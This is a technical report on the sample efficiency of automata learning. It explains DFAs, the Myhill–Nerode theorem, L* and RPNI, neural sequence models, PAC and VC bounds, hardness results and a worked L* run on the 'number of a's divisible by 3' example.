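# Learning finite automata from data: the sample efficiency of L*, RPNI and neural sequence models

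## Finite automata, the learners and the ways of counting data

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string of symbols from left to right, and after each symbol it either moves to a new state or stays in the same one. Its current state is its only record of what it has read. People use finite automata to verify software, process language and analyse network protocols. Automata learning is the task of inferring the automaton behind a system's behaviour from observations of that behaviour alone.

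The two best-known algorithms for learning finite automata from data, L* and RPNI, date from 1987 and 1992. Neural networks can also learn to imitate an automaton from examples, without producing an explicit machine, but they often need far more data. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) reports a difference of orders of magnitude on a set of controller benchmarks. How much such a figure shows depends on what each learner assumes and on what the experimenters count as a piece of data.

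### The machines and a running example

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of input letters, a start state, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter, and a set of accepting states. A DFA accepts a string if reading the string from the start state ends in an accepting state, and otherwise rejects it. The strings it accepts make up its language. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

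The running example is a DFA over the letters a and b that accepts a string when its number of a's is divisible by 3. Zero is divisible by 3, so the machine accepts the empty string.

| State | Number of a's so far, divided by 3, leaves | Next state on a | Next state on b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | 0 | q1 | q0 | accept |
| q1 | 1 | q2 | q1 | reject |
| q2 | 2 | q0 | q2 | reject |

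On the string abaab, the machine goes from q0 to q1, stays there for the b, moves to q2 and then back to q0, and stays in q0 for the final b, so it accepts. The task is a simple case of modular addition (adding up a list of numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number), with a standing for 1 and b for 0. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, use modular addition as a main test of state tracking, which means updating a record of the current state as each input arrives.

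Many real systems produce output at every step instead of a single verdict at the end. A Moore machine's output depends on its current state, while a Mealy machine's output depends on both the current state and the incoming letter. A DFA is in effect a Moore machine with two possible outputs, accept and reject. A Moore machine can be turned into a Mealy machine by labelling each transition with the output of the state it leads to. In the example, the transition from q2 on the letter a would be labelled "accept". The choice of outputs greatly affects how easily a learner can tell states apart. If the example machine emitted the remainder (0, 1 or 2) at each step, every output would identify the current state. If it emits only accept or reject, q1 and q2 give the same output, and a learner can distinguish them only by how they respond to further letters.

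### States as classes of prefixes

An observer who sees only verdicts never sees the names q0, q1 and q2. The states are there to find all the same. Take two prefixes x and y, and call a suffix z distinguishing if exactly one of the strings xz and yz belongs to the language. If x and y led to the same state, z would carry the machine on to the same final state in both cases and the verdicts would agree. A distinguishing suffix therefore proves that x and y reach different states in every DFA for the language, as Trevisan and Williams show in *Notes on State Minimization* (2017). For the running example, three prefixes and two suffixes are enough:

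| Prefix | State | Verdict with nothing appended | Verdict with a appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | q0 | accept | reject |
| a | q1 | reject | reject |
| aa | q2 | reject | accept |

The empty suffix separates q0 from q1 and q2, but it does not separate q1 from q2. The suffix a does, because one more a brings the count to two if the automaton is in q1 and to three if it is in q2. No single suffix could separate all three states, because a yes-or-no answer divides prefixes into at most two groups.

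Two prefixes are equivalent when no suffix distinguishes them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, as given in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications* (Malkin, 2024), a language is regular if and only if its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language. The argument above proves half of the theorem, since k prefixes that are all distinguishable from one another force any DFA to have at least k states. The other half of the proof builds a DFA from the classes. The start state is the class of the empty string, the letter a takes the class of x to the class of xa, and a class is accepting if its members belong to the language. This works because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent after another letter. If a suffix z distinguished xa from ya, then az would distinguish x from y.

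The states are a property of the language, so a learner can in principle identify them just from input strings and whether each is accepted or rejected. It needs a prefix that leads to each state and suffixes that separate the states. The minimisation procedure of Trevisan and Williams implies that if any suffix separates two states of an n-state DFA, one of at most n − 1 letters does.

The theorem also shows that no DFA accepts the language of strings with equally many 0s and 1s. This language has infinitely many classes, because each run of k zeros needs a different number of 1s to balance it. Even a regular language can require a large DFA. Malkin shows that the smallest DFA for "the n-th symbol from the end is 1" has 2ⁿ states, which is more than a million for n = 20. Assuming a small automaton therefore excludes some rules that are easy to state in English.

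### The learners

Hosseinkhani and Leucker (2025), in *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning*, draw two distinctions that together classify all the learners in this report. A symbolic learner returns an explicit automaton, while a sub-symbolic one, such as a neural network, adjusts numerical parameters. An active learner chooses its questions, while a passive learner learns from a fixed set of labelled strings.

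L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, is a symbolic, active learner that relies on a teacher to answer its questions. It can ask whether a given string belongs to the language (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). The teacher answers an equivalence query with "yes" or a counterexample. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* class L* as exact learning, meaning that it learns the target language with no margin of error.

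RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992, is symbolic and passive. It arranges the training strings in a tree and merges states as long as no label contradicts the merge. It is fast in practice, though Hosseinkhani and Leucker point out that it does not always return the smallest automaton that fits the data. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete in general.

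A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden vector, using a learned function of the previous vector and the new symbol. *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) draws a parallel with automata in which hidden vectors correspond to states, the initial vector to the start state, and a classifier on the last vector to the accept-or-reject verdict. But hidden vectors can vary continuously, and the design does not limit a network to three of them for a three-state task.

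A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has no such running summary. It computes each output from all the symbols so far, so it can recompute the state at every step, for instance by counting all the a's at once.

State-space models are recurrent models with a linear update. In the basic form that Fishell and colleagues use, the state vector x, the input μ and the output y obey

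x(t+1) = A x(t) + B μ(t),  y(t) = C x(t),

where training sets the matrices A, B and C. The plus sign is a real difference from an automaton. It makes the contribution of a letter independent of the current state, whereas in the example the letter a moves the machine forward from q0 and back to the start from q2. Some variants let the matrix A change with the input letter, which restores the joint dependence.

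All three kinds of network learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and the training program changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. It usually goes through the same data many times, and each pass is called an epoch.

### Inductive bias and where it comes from

Suppose the training data consists of four strings: the machine accepts the empty string and aaa, and rejects a and aa. Divisibility by 3 fits. So does "no a's, or at least three of them", and so does a machine that accepts those two strings and nothing else. The data cannot decide between them. Inductive bias is whatever does. A preference for the fewest states, for example, settles the whole a-column of the transition table from these four strings, since two states cannot produce the pattern and three can do so in only one way. (The b-column stays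 open until some string contains a b.)

One source of bias is the set of hypotheses the learner can express, which Gordon and desJardins (1995) call representational bias in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. The bias is strong if the set is small and correct if the set contains the target. In the running example, allowing only DFAs with at most two states is a strong but incorrect bias, while allowing at most three is strong and correct. Allowing all DFAs is also correct, but it is of little use by itself because some DFA fits any finite set of labelled strings without contradictions, even if it needs a separate state for every prefix. Learners save data by limiting the number of states or preferring fewer.

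A neural network's architecture fixes the set of hypotheses and makes some easier to learn than others. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that a recurrent network, unlike a transformer, must store everything it will need from the past in its current hidden vector, which favours a step-by-step update that works at any length. They call this an "induction bias", after the induction step of a mathematical proof.

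A second source of bias is the search procedure. Gordon and desJardins call this kind procedural bias. RPNI tries mergers in a fixed order, and a different order may produce a different automaton. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes gradient descent as a way of breaking ties among models that fit the data equally well. In linear regression with at least as many features as data points, it provably reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For deep networks, the tie-breaking is much harder to characterise. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) uses "implicit bias" for the effect of the optimiser and reserves "inductive bias" for that of the architecture. The wider sense of "inductive bias", which covers both, is more convenient for comparing networks with algorithms that have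 no architecture.

The training objective is the remaining source. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. When the data points lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, although many other curves the model can represent also pass through the points. Wilson calls this a soft bias because it rules nothing out. A penalty for each additional state would similarly favor smaller automata without ruling out larger ones. The objective also determines whether the loss scores only the final verdict or the output after every letter. The second option requires more labels.

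Researchers disagree about whether preferring simple hypotheses gives any reason to expect correct predictions on new strings. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that the classical theorems support only a preference for small classes of models, and they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to its success on new data. Wilson is more optimistic and relies on a bound with a larger penalty for hypotheses given less weight before the data came in. The disagreement matters much less for automata, because there are only finitely many different DFAs with at most n states over a fixed alphabet, so preferring few states amounts to preferring a small class. But no theorem gives a reason to believe that the target has few states. Gordon and desJardins note that no learner beats another when results are averaged over all possible problems, so L* and RPNI can save data only on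 targets that suit them.

### What counts as a sample

Take one run of the example machine on 20 letters, with a verdict after each letter. Such a recorded run is a trace. Its size depends on the unit:

| Unit | Count for one 20-step trace |
|---|---|
| Distinct traces | 1 |
| Labelled prefixes | 20 |
| Input letters, with the trace written once | 20 |
| Input letters, with every prefix written out | 210 |
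| Queries, if each returns the full sequence of outputs | 1 |
| Queries, if each returns one verdict | 20 |
| Traces processed in 100 epochs | 100 |
| Labels processed in 100 epochs | 2,000 |

Each of these counts is valid, but a study that counts one learner's data in traces and another's in labels processed can report a thousandfold gap on identical data.

Fishell and colleagues use a different unit for each learner. For L* they report the average number of queries. For RPNI they report the number of 20-step traces, although each trace goes into the algorithm as a set of labelled prefixes. For the state-space model they multiply the epoch of highest accuracy by 9,000, the number of training traces. They allow up to 1,000 epochs, so the count can reach 9 million samples for a training file of 9,000 traces. This is a fair measure of computing effort but a poor measure of how much someone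 had to observe, because a second pass over a file requires no new observation.

Ebrahimi and colleagues instead count only unique training sequences. Their measure is the smallest training set on which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates, five random seeds each) succeeds, with up to 250,000 optimisation steps per run. This count excludes repeated presentations of the same sequence, up to 14 failed runs, and the separate validation data used to judge the runs. It also excludes sequence length, even though longer sequences provide more labels when the network receives one at every step.

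Queries are also an awkward unit of data, because there is no reason to expect answers to different types of query to be equally informative. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied six types, including membership and equivalence queries. A membership query about a DFA returns yes or no, while an equivalence query can return a counterexample, a whole string that the learner did not have to find. In practice there is seldom a teacher who can certify an automaton as correct, so the experimenter runs many test strings instead. Hosseinkhani and Leucker warn that high accuracy may require heavy testing. If all this testing is counted as one equivalence query, most of the strings used are left out of the count.

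Labelled prefixes also pose a statistical problem, because standard learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Twenty prefixes of the same trace are not independent, since each contains all the shorter ones, so they cannot be counted as 20 examples in bounds that assume independence.

### What counts as success

The strictest standard is exact identification, which requires the learned automaton to agree with the target on every string. When both automata are explicit, one can check this by minimising them and comparing the results. A neural network has no transition table to compare, so experimenters instead measure its accuracy on a sample of test strings.

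That accuracy can be measured per step, as the share of individual outputs that are correct, or per whole trace, as the share of traces on which every output is correct. The two can differ greatly. On random 20-letter traces of the running example, with a and b equally likely, a useless model that answers "reject" at every step is right on about 67 per cent of steps. It is right on a whole trace only if the trace begins with a and contains at most one further a, which is true of 20 of the 1,048,576 possible traces.

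The two measures still differ for better models. If errors were independent, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step would get about 82 per cent of 20-step traces entirely right. But errors in state tracking tend to persist. A model that misses one a has the wrong remainder from then on, and gives the wrong verdict on roughly two of every three later steps unless another mistake cancels the first.

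Even whole-trace accuracy depends on where the traces come from. Fishell and colleagues test a learned automaton by generating 1,000 traces from it and checking how many the original machine accepts. They test the network on held-out inputs and require it to reproduce all the outputs. The first test can miss gaps in what the automaton has learned. A fragment of the example machine with only the b-transition at q0 would generate only strings of b's, each with the correct verdict, and score 100 per cent.

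## How much data a small automaton needs in principle

If a learned automaton only has to be right on most strings, a counting argument shows how many random examples are enough. Specifying a DFA with n states over k letters means choosing a next state for each of the kn pairs of state and letter, and choosing whether each state accepts. There are therefore at most n^(kn) × 2ⁿ such machines. The choice of start state doesn't increase this count, because the names of the states are arbitrary. For ten states and two letters, the bound is 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about 10²³.

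### From a count to a sample size

A hypothesis is consistent if it agrees with every label in the training data. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, considers a learner that returns any consistent hypothesis from a finite class H containing the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, its hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new strings, provided that the number m of random training examples satisfies

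m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

To prove the bound, we call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

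For ten-state DFAs over two letters, ln|H| is about 53. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 × (53 + 3), or about 5,600 labelled strings. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of machines, so 10²³ candidates need relatively few examples. Raising confidence by lowering δ to one in a million adds only about 1,100 strings, but halving the error tolerance ε doubles the total.

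The count includes many duplicates, because renaming the states of a machine leaves its language unchanged. Ishigami and Tani (1994), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimensions of finite automata with n states*, show that at most 2ⁿ × n^(kn)/(n − 1)! different languages remain. The table gives the bound under both counts, for a two-letter alphabet and the same ε and δ.

| States | Random strings, simple count | Random strings, duplicates removed |
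|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 5,600 | 4,300 |
| 20 | 13,700 | 9,700 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 63,000 |

The first row covers the running example. Far fewer strings can be enough if they are well chosen rather than random. The empty string, a, aa and aaa were enough to tell the example's three states apart.

Success in this sense can also fall well short of exact identification. For example, a DFA that accepts only one particular string of 18 letters has 20 states, of which 19 count the correct letters so far and one absorbs every mistake. A sample of 13,700 random 18-letter strings satisfies the bound, but has a 95 per cent chance of missing the accepted string. If it is missing, a one-state machine that rejects everything fits the data. That machine is wrong on only one string in 262,144, so it easily meets the 1 per cent standard.

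The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of strings that the machines in a class can label in every possible way, gives a lower limit on the data. Within such a set, the labels of some strings give no information about the labels of the others. Ishigami and Tani prove that for a fixed alphabet of k ≥ 2 letters, the VC dimension of DFAs with at most n states is (k − 1 + o(1)) n log₂ n, where the o(1) term vanishes as n grows. For ten states and two letters the leading term is about 33, although the correction may be large for so small a machine. They also show that even a learner that chooses its own membership and equivalence queries needs at least on the order of n log n of them.

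*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a general sample bound in terms of this dimension. For a dimension of 33, the bound is about 270,000 strings, almost fifty times the figure from simple counting. Both figures are valid guarantees, but they differ too much for either to be read as a forecast of how many strings a learner will need.

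Blumer and colleagues also prove that a single sample size can suffice for every target and distribution only if the VC dimension is finite, and for DFAs of unlimited size it is infinite. However, a learner need not know the number of states in advance. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) gives a bound on the gap between training error and true error that holds for all DFAs at once. The bound grows with the number of states in the hypothesis, so unnecessary states weaken the guarantee.

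Further assumptions reduce the data requirement even more. In the running example, the order of the letters doesn't matter, only the number of a's. For such commutative DFAs, *The VC-Dimensions of Finite Automata with N States* (Ishigami and Tani, 1993) gives a VC dimension of about n, without the log n factor.

### Why the number of weights gives no comparable figure

The same formula applies to neural networks. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^320,000 possible settings, so the bound for the same ε and δ is about 22 million examples. This guarantee covers even a learner that returns the worst of the settings that fit the data, but gradient descent is not such a learner. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, note that when a network has many more weights than training examples, most settings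 with zero training error would do very badly on new data, but the implicit bias of gradient descent may well lead it to settings that predict correctly. Gradient descent can therefore need far fewer than 22 million examples.

The figure can also be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the learner finds a consistent hypothesis. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, study a function that a small network can express exactly but that training fails to find. A network's data needs therefore depend less on what its weights could express than on which weight settings training can reach and which it tends to settle on. The count of small machines is informative for a symbolic learner that returns the smallest consistent DFA, because the count and the learner's choice are both based on the number of states.

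### Finding a small automaton that fits

Such a learner still has to find the automaton. A tree with a separate state for every prefix always fits the data, but it is about as large as the data and amounts to memorising it. The counting bound applies only when the learner chooses a machine from a small class, and checking all 10²³ ten-state candidates at a billion per second would take over three million years.

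Cleverer searches are much faster on many inputs, but probably no algorithm is fast on all of them. Gold showed in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with a given number of states fits a set of labelled strings. An efficient algorithm for this problem would therefore yield efficient algorithms for thousands of other search problems for which nobody has found one. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which can be smaller than DFAs. For example, a Mealy machine needs only one state to report whether the latest letter was 0, while a DFA needs two. They found counterexamples to two later adaptations of the proof and gave a correct proof for DFAs over a two-letter alphabet.

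A more recent proof by Zhang, restated with a small change in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026), shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from graph colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether K colours are enough to colour a set of points so that any two points joined by a line differ. Each point and each line becomes a letter. The target accepts the empty string and rejects every one-letter string that names a point. For a line e between points p and q, it accepts pe and rejects qe. The suffix e therefore distinguishes p from q, so they must lead to different states, while points without a line between them may share one. These states correspond to colours, so a DFA with K + 1 states fits the data exactly when K colours are enough for the graph. The labels only rule out some prefixes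 sharing a state, and the hard part is finding the grouping that uses the fewest states.

The problem remains hard in the worst case even when the data includes a label after every letter. Dumitru and colleagues prove that it is still NP-complete when the data consists of the labels for all prefixes of one binary string, which is what an observer records from a single run of a Moore machine.

Finding a consistent DFA only somewhat larger than the smallest is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, show that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a DFA whose size is below a constant power of the smallest possible size. This holds even for two letters, and even if the algorithm may return a regular expression instead of a DFA. The result rules out, for example, an efficient algorithm that always finds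 a consistent DFA with at most n² states. Such an algorithm would return at most 100 states for a ten-state target, and 99,000 random strings would then be enough. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthens the result by showing that, for a sample of size m, it is NP-hard to tell whether some consistent DFA has as few as m^0.01 states or every consistent DFA has at least m^0.99. The tree that memorises the data is thus close to the best that an efficient algorithm can guarantee.

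### Learners that may return anything

All these results concern learners that must output an automaton or a similar description, whereas a neural network outputs only predictions. Kearns and Valiant proved in 1994 that no efficient algorithm can learn DFAs even if it only has to predict, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard. As *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) restates the theorem, an algorithm that efficiently learned DFAs from random examples, even to an accuracy only slightly better than guessing, could be turned into an efficient method for breaking the RSA cipher. Anyone with a public key can encrypt random messages and so produce unlimited labelled examples of decryption. A learner that generalised from these to new ciphertexts would have broken the cipher, whatever form its hypothesis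 took.

Bhattamishra and colleagues extend the result to much richer labels. Their learner receives only accepted strings, but for every prefix it is also told whether the language contains that prefix and which next letters can still lead to acceptance. A binary string of N letters therefore has 3(N + 1) labels. For some tasks, these labels greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If the rule is a conjunction such as "the second letter is 1 and the fourth is 0", one example is enough to identify it, whereas with only accept-or-reject labels the number needed grows in proportion to N.

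For DFAs in general, the extra labels do not remove the barrier. The proof takes a DFA A that accepts only strings of N letters and builds a new machine that accepts a string of N + 1 letters if the last letter is 1 or if A accepts the first N. Before position N, both letters can lead to acceptance and no prefix is accepted, so the labels are the same for every string. At position N, the letter 0 leads to acceptance exactly when A accepts. Only this label carries information, and it is the same as the accept-or-reject label in the original problem. Since the construction adds at most N + 1 states, an efficient learner for the rich labels would also solve the original problem efficiently. The authors had argued the opposite in a 2023 workshop paper and now report that this claim was incorrect. They note that the new result covers neural models trained to match such labels.

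These theorems concern random data from a distribution that may be unhelpful. They do not rule out success for L*, which chooses its own strings, or for RPNI when its data contains a characteristic sample, a set of strings informative enough to guarantee that it finds the correct automaton.

### The parity of a hidden subset

A simpler example separates the kinds of learner without cryptography. It uses a secret subset S of the positions 1 to N. A binary string of N letters belongs to the language if it has an odd number of 1s at the positions in S. With N = 4 and S = {1, 3}, the string 1001 belongs to the language and 1010 does not. A DFA has to track its position in the string and whether the count so far is odd or even. For this, 2N + 1 states are enough (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025, *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*).

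A learner that knows the target is a parity needs only N membership queries. It asks about each string with a single 1, and the answer is yes exactly when the position of that 1 is in S. Random examples work almost as well. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2 with one unknown per position, and Gaussian elimination solves the system once there are about N independent equations. For N = 30, forty random examples determine S with a probability above 99.9 per cent. The counting bound, with the same ε and δ as before, is about 55,000 examples because it covers all 61-state DFAs, not just parities.

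In the statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner cannot see individual examples. It submits a function of a string and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution to within a tolerance τ. For instance, it can estimate how often the third letter matches the label. On uniformly random strings, such queries reveal almost nothing about a parity. A guess that gets all but one position of S right matches the true label on exactly half of all strings, the same as a guess that gets every position wrong, so the learner cannot tell when a guess is close.

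The squared correlations of any one query with the 2^N possible parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can shift the answer by more than τ. If the reply is consistent with all the other parities, the query can rule out only these. For N = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of about 10³⁰ candidates, so in the worst case the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries, compared with 100 if it can use membership queries.

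### How far the limit covers gradient descent

Gradient descent on a neural network is usually modelled as a statistical-query algorithm, because each entry of the gradient is an average, over the training examples, of some function of the string and its label. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) uses this model, under which gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in N, even though networks of size proportional to N can express every parity.

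How well the statistical query model describes stochastic gradient descent depends on the batch size and on the rounding error ρ of the gradients, as Abbe and colleagues show. Each step uses the average over a batch of examples, and when the batch is small, that average can reveal details of individual examples. With ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001, and batches of fewer than 128 examples, gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. With batches well above a million, it is no stronger than statistical queries. Their results don't settle what happens between these sizes. The positive result has little practical relevance, however, because it relies on networks built for the purpose, which Shoshani and Shamir describe as contrived.

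Shoshani and Shamir identify two weaknesses in the statistical-query explanation. First, it allows the errors in the averages to be adversarial, while real gradient noise is random. Second, it shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which may differ from one algorithm to the next. It therefore does not cover a fixed target such as the parity of all N positions, which a two-state DFA computes. In practice, standard gradient methods also fail on this parity once N is moderately large.

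Their own theorem covers fixed parities and random noise. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero whenever their input is negative), random Gaussian initial weights, and Gaussian noise added at each step. For almost all random weights, the gradient signal is exponentially small in the size of S, so the weights move as they would under noise alone. Because the constants are large, the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of a million steps unless S contains at least about 250 positions. The theorem does not extend to recurrent networks or transformers, so how much data those need to track a state has to be determined by experiment.

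Richer labels can also make learning easier. Suppose the learner sees the running parity after each letter. If position i is in S, the parity changes at step i on half of all random strings; otherwise it never changes there. The learner can therefore identify S from N easily estimated averages, one per position, which removes the exponential barrier. Other automata can remain hard even when the learner sees more than a verdict. Giapitzakis and colleagues construct a family of n! machines with n states, and tell the learner the start state and the final state of each run. After enough random letters, any two machines in the family end in the same state about 1/n of the time, as often as chance would produce, so statistical queries cannot efficiently tell them apart. The construction uses an alphabet of order n³ ln n letters and strings of length order n² ln n, so it bears little resemblance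 to a small controller with few inputs.

Neural networks learn many practical tasks well, and Furman and colleagues take this as evidence that such tasks have some property that hidden parities lack. They looked for this property in tree tensor networks, a simplified class of models that can express parities. Under a condition on the size of the weights, these models have no false optima for any target they can express. However, a region around the half-learned solution becomes exponentially flat as the number of inputs grows, which can slow training on parity. It is unclear how common such obstacles are among small automata. Whether statistical queries can learn a randomly chosen DFA from uniformly random strings has been an open problem since 2010.

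## L*: learning an automaton by asking questions

L* avoids the obstacles to learning from random examples by choosing which strings to query. Angluin (1987) showed in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* that L* identifies any regular language exactly with polynomially many queries.

L* uses both membership and equivalence queries because neither type is enough by itself. Any finite set of membership answers is consistent with infinitely many regular languages (lecture notes, University of Warsaw), so membership queries alone can never identify the target language. Equivalence queries alone eventually can, since the learner can propose one DFA after another, but the search is impractically long. However, equivalence queries alone are enough for a polynomial-time learner if the teacher always returns the first counterexample in a fixed ordering of the strings (Fisman,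 2018, *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*).

### The observation table

Fisman explains the idea with an infinite matrix that has a row and a column for every string. The entry in row u and column v is 1 if the string uv belongs to the language and 0 if it does not. Two prefixes have identical rows exactly when no suffix distinguishes them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the matrix of a regular language has only finitely many distinct rows, one for each state of the smallest DFA. L* searches for a small part of the matrix in which these rows already differ.

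L* records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. The columns are labelled by a set E of suffixes, and the rows by a set S of prefixes and all their one-letter extensions. The prefixes in S represent candidate states, and the extensions show where the transitions lead. The learner fills each cell by making a membership query, unless it already knows the answer. At the start, S and E contain only the empty string.

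The learner can build an automaton from the table once the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if the row of every extension is also the row of some prefix in S. An extension whose row matches no row in S leads to a state that S does not yet cover, so the learner adds that extension to S. The table is consistent if any two prefixes in S with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter is appended to both. If appending the letter c instead gives rows that differ in the column of suffix e, then the suffix ce distinguishes the original two prefixes, and the learner adds ce to E.

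A closed and consistent table defines a hypothesis. Each distinct row in S becomes a state, and the letter c takes the row of s to the row of sc. This next state exists because the table is closed, and it is unique because the table is consistent. The start state is the row of the empty string, and a state is accepting if its entry under the empty suffix is 1. The learner then asks an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to S, fills in the new cells and makes the table closed and consistent again.

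### A full run

The target is the running example, the DFA that accepts strings in which the number of a's is divisible by 3. The learner first asks about the empty string, a and b. The answers are 1, 0 and 1. The row of a differs from the only row in S, so the table is not closed. The learner adds a to S and asks about aa and ab.

| Prefix | In S | Empty suffix |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | yes | 1 |
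| a | yes | 0 |
| b | no | 1 |
| aa | no | 0 |
| ab | no | 0 |

This table is closed, and it is consistent because no two prefixes in S share a row. The hypothesis has two states. It starts in the accepting state, moves to the rejecting state at the first a, and stays there, so it accepts the strings without any a's.

The shortest counterexample is aaa, which the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The learner adds aa and aaa to S (a is there already) and asks about aaa, aab, aaaa and aaab. Now a and aa both have the entry 0 under the empty suffix, but after one more a their entries are 0 and 1. The table is inconsistent, and the learner adds the suffix a to E. The second column brings the table to its final form:

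| Prefix | In S | Empty suffix | Suffix a |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | yes | 1 | 0 |
| a | yes | 0 | 0 |
| aa | yes | 0 | 1 |
| aaa | yes | 1 | 0 |
| b | no | 1 | 0 |
| ab | no | 0 | 0 |
| aab | no | 0 | 1 |
| aaaa | no | 0 | 0 |
| aaab | no | 1 | 0 |

The table has three different rows, and the row for aaa is the same as the row for the empty string, so the third a leads back to the start. The hypothesis now matches the target, and the teacher answers "yes" to the second equivalence query.

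The table has 18 cells, but several of them hold the same string. For instance, the prefix a with the suffix a gives the same string as the prefix aa with the empty suffix. Counting each string once gives 14 membership queries:

| Step | New strings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | empty string, a, b | 3 |
| Add a to S | aa, ab | 5 |
| Add the counterexample and its prefixes to S | aaa, aab, aaaa, aaab | 9 |
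| Add the suffix a to E | ba, aba, aaba, aaaaa, aaaba | 14 |

A thrifty learner could manage with 13. The hypothesis rejected aaa and the teacher called it a counterexample, so the target must accept it.

### How many queries L* needs

Prefixes with different rows lead to different states, so the table for an n-state target has at most n different rows. The hypothesis is the smallest DFA that agrees with the table. A counterexample adds a string on which this DFA is wrong, so the next hypothesis has at least one more state. L* therefore asks at most n equivalence queries, including the final one.

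The size of the table limits the number of membership queries. Each suffix that the learner adds to E splits a group of equal rows, which can happen at most n − 1 times, so the table has at most n columns. S grows by at most n − 1 prefixes when the learner closes the table, and by at most m with each counterexample, where m is the length of the longest one. S therefore has on the order of mn prefixes, each with k one-letter extensions. The total is on the order of kmn² queries, the bound that *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives for L*.

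The factor m can be a problem because the teacher chooses the counterexamples. If the teacher had returned a string of 300 a's instead of aaa in the run above, L* would have added all 300 prefixes to S and needed 905 membership queries to find the same three states.

Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, avoided most of these queries by extracting a single suffix from each counterexample. The University of Oxford notes present the method as follows. Each state of the hypothesis has one prefix in S that leads to it. The learner replaces the first i letters of the counterexample with the prefix for the state that the hypothesis reaches after reading them, then asks whether the resulting string belongs to the language. When i = 0, the string is unchanged, so the answer is the correct label for the counterexample. When i is the full length, the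 answer matches the hypothesis's classification of the counterexample, which is the opposite. The answer must therefore change between two consecutive values of i, and binary search finds such a place with about log₂ m queries. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* reduces the task to finding two unequal neighbours in a sequence that begins with 0 and ends with 1. It adds that the original method is tricky to implement and that people have sometimes disputed its correctness.

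In the example, the two-state hypothesis reaches the state of prefix a after the first letter of aaa and stays there. Replacing the first letter with this prefix gives a followed by aa, which the target accepts, while replacing the first two letters gives a followed by a, which it rejects. The hypothesis therefore goes wrong at the second letter, where it treats aa and a as the same state even though the remaining suffix a distinguishes them. The learner adds only the prefix aa and the suffix a, and the whole run takes 11 membership queries instead of 14. With 300 a's as the counterexample, it takes at most 23, though many of the queried strings are long.

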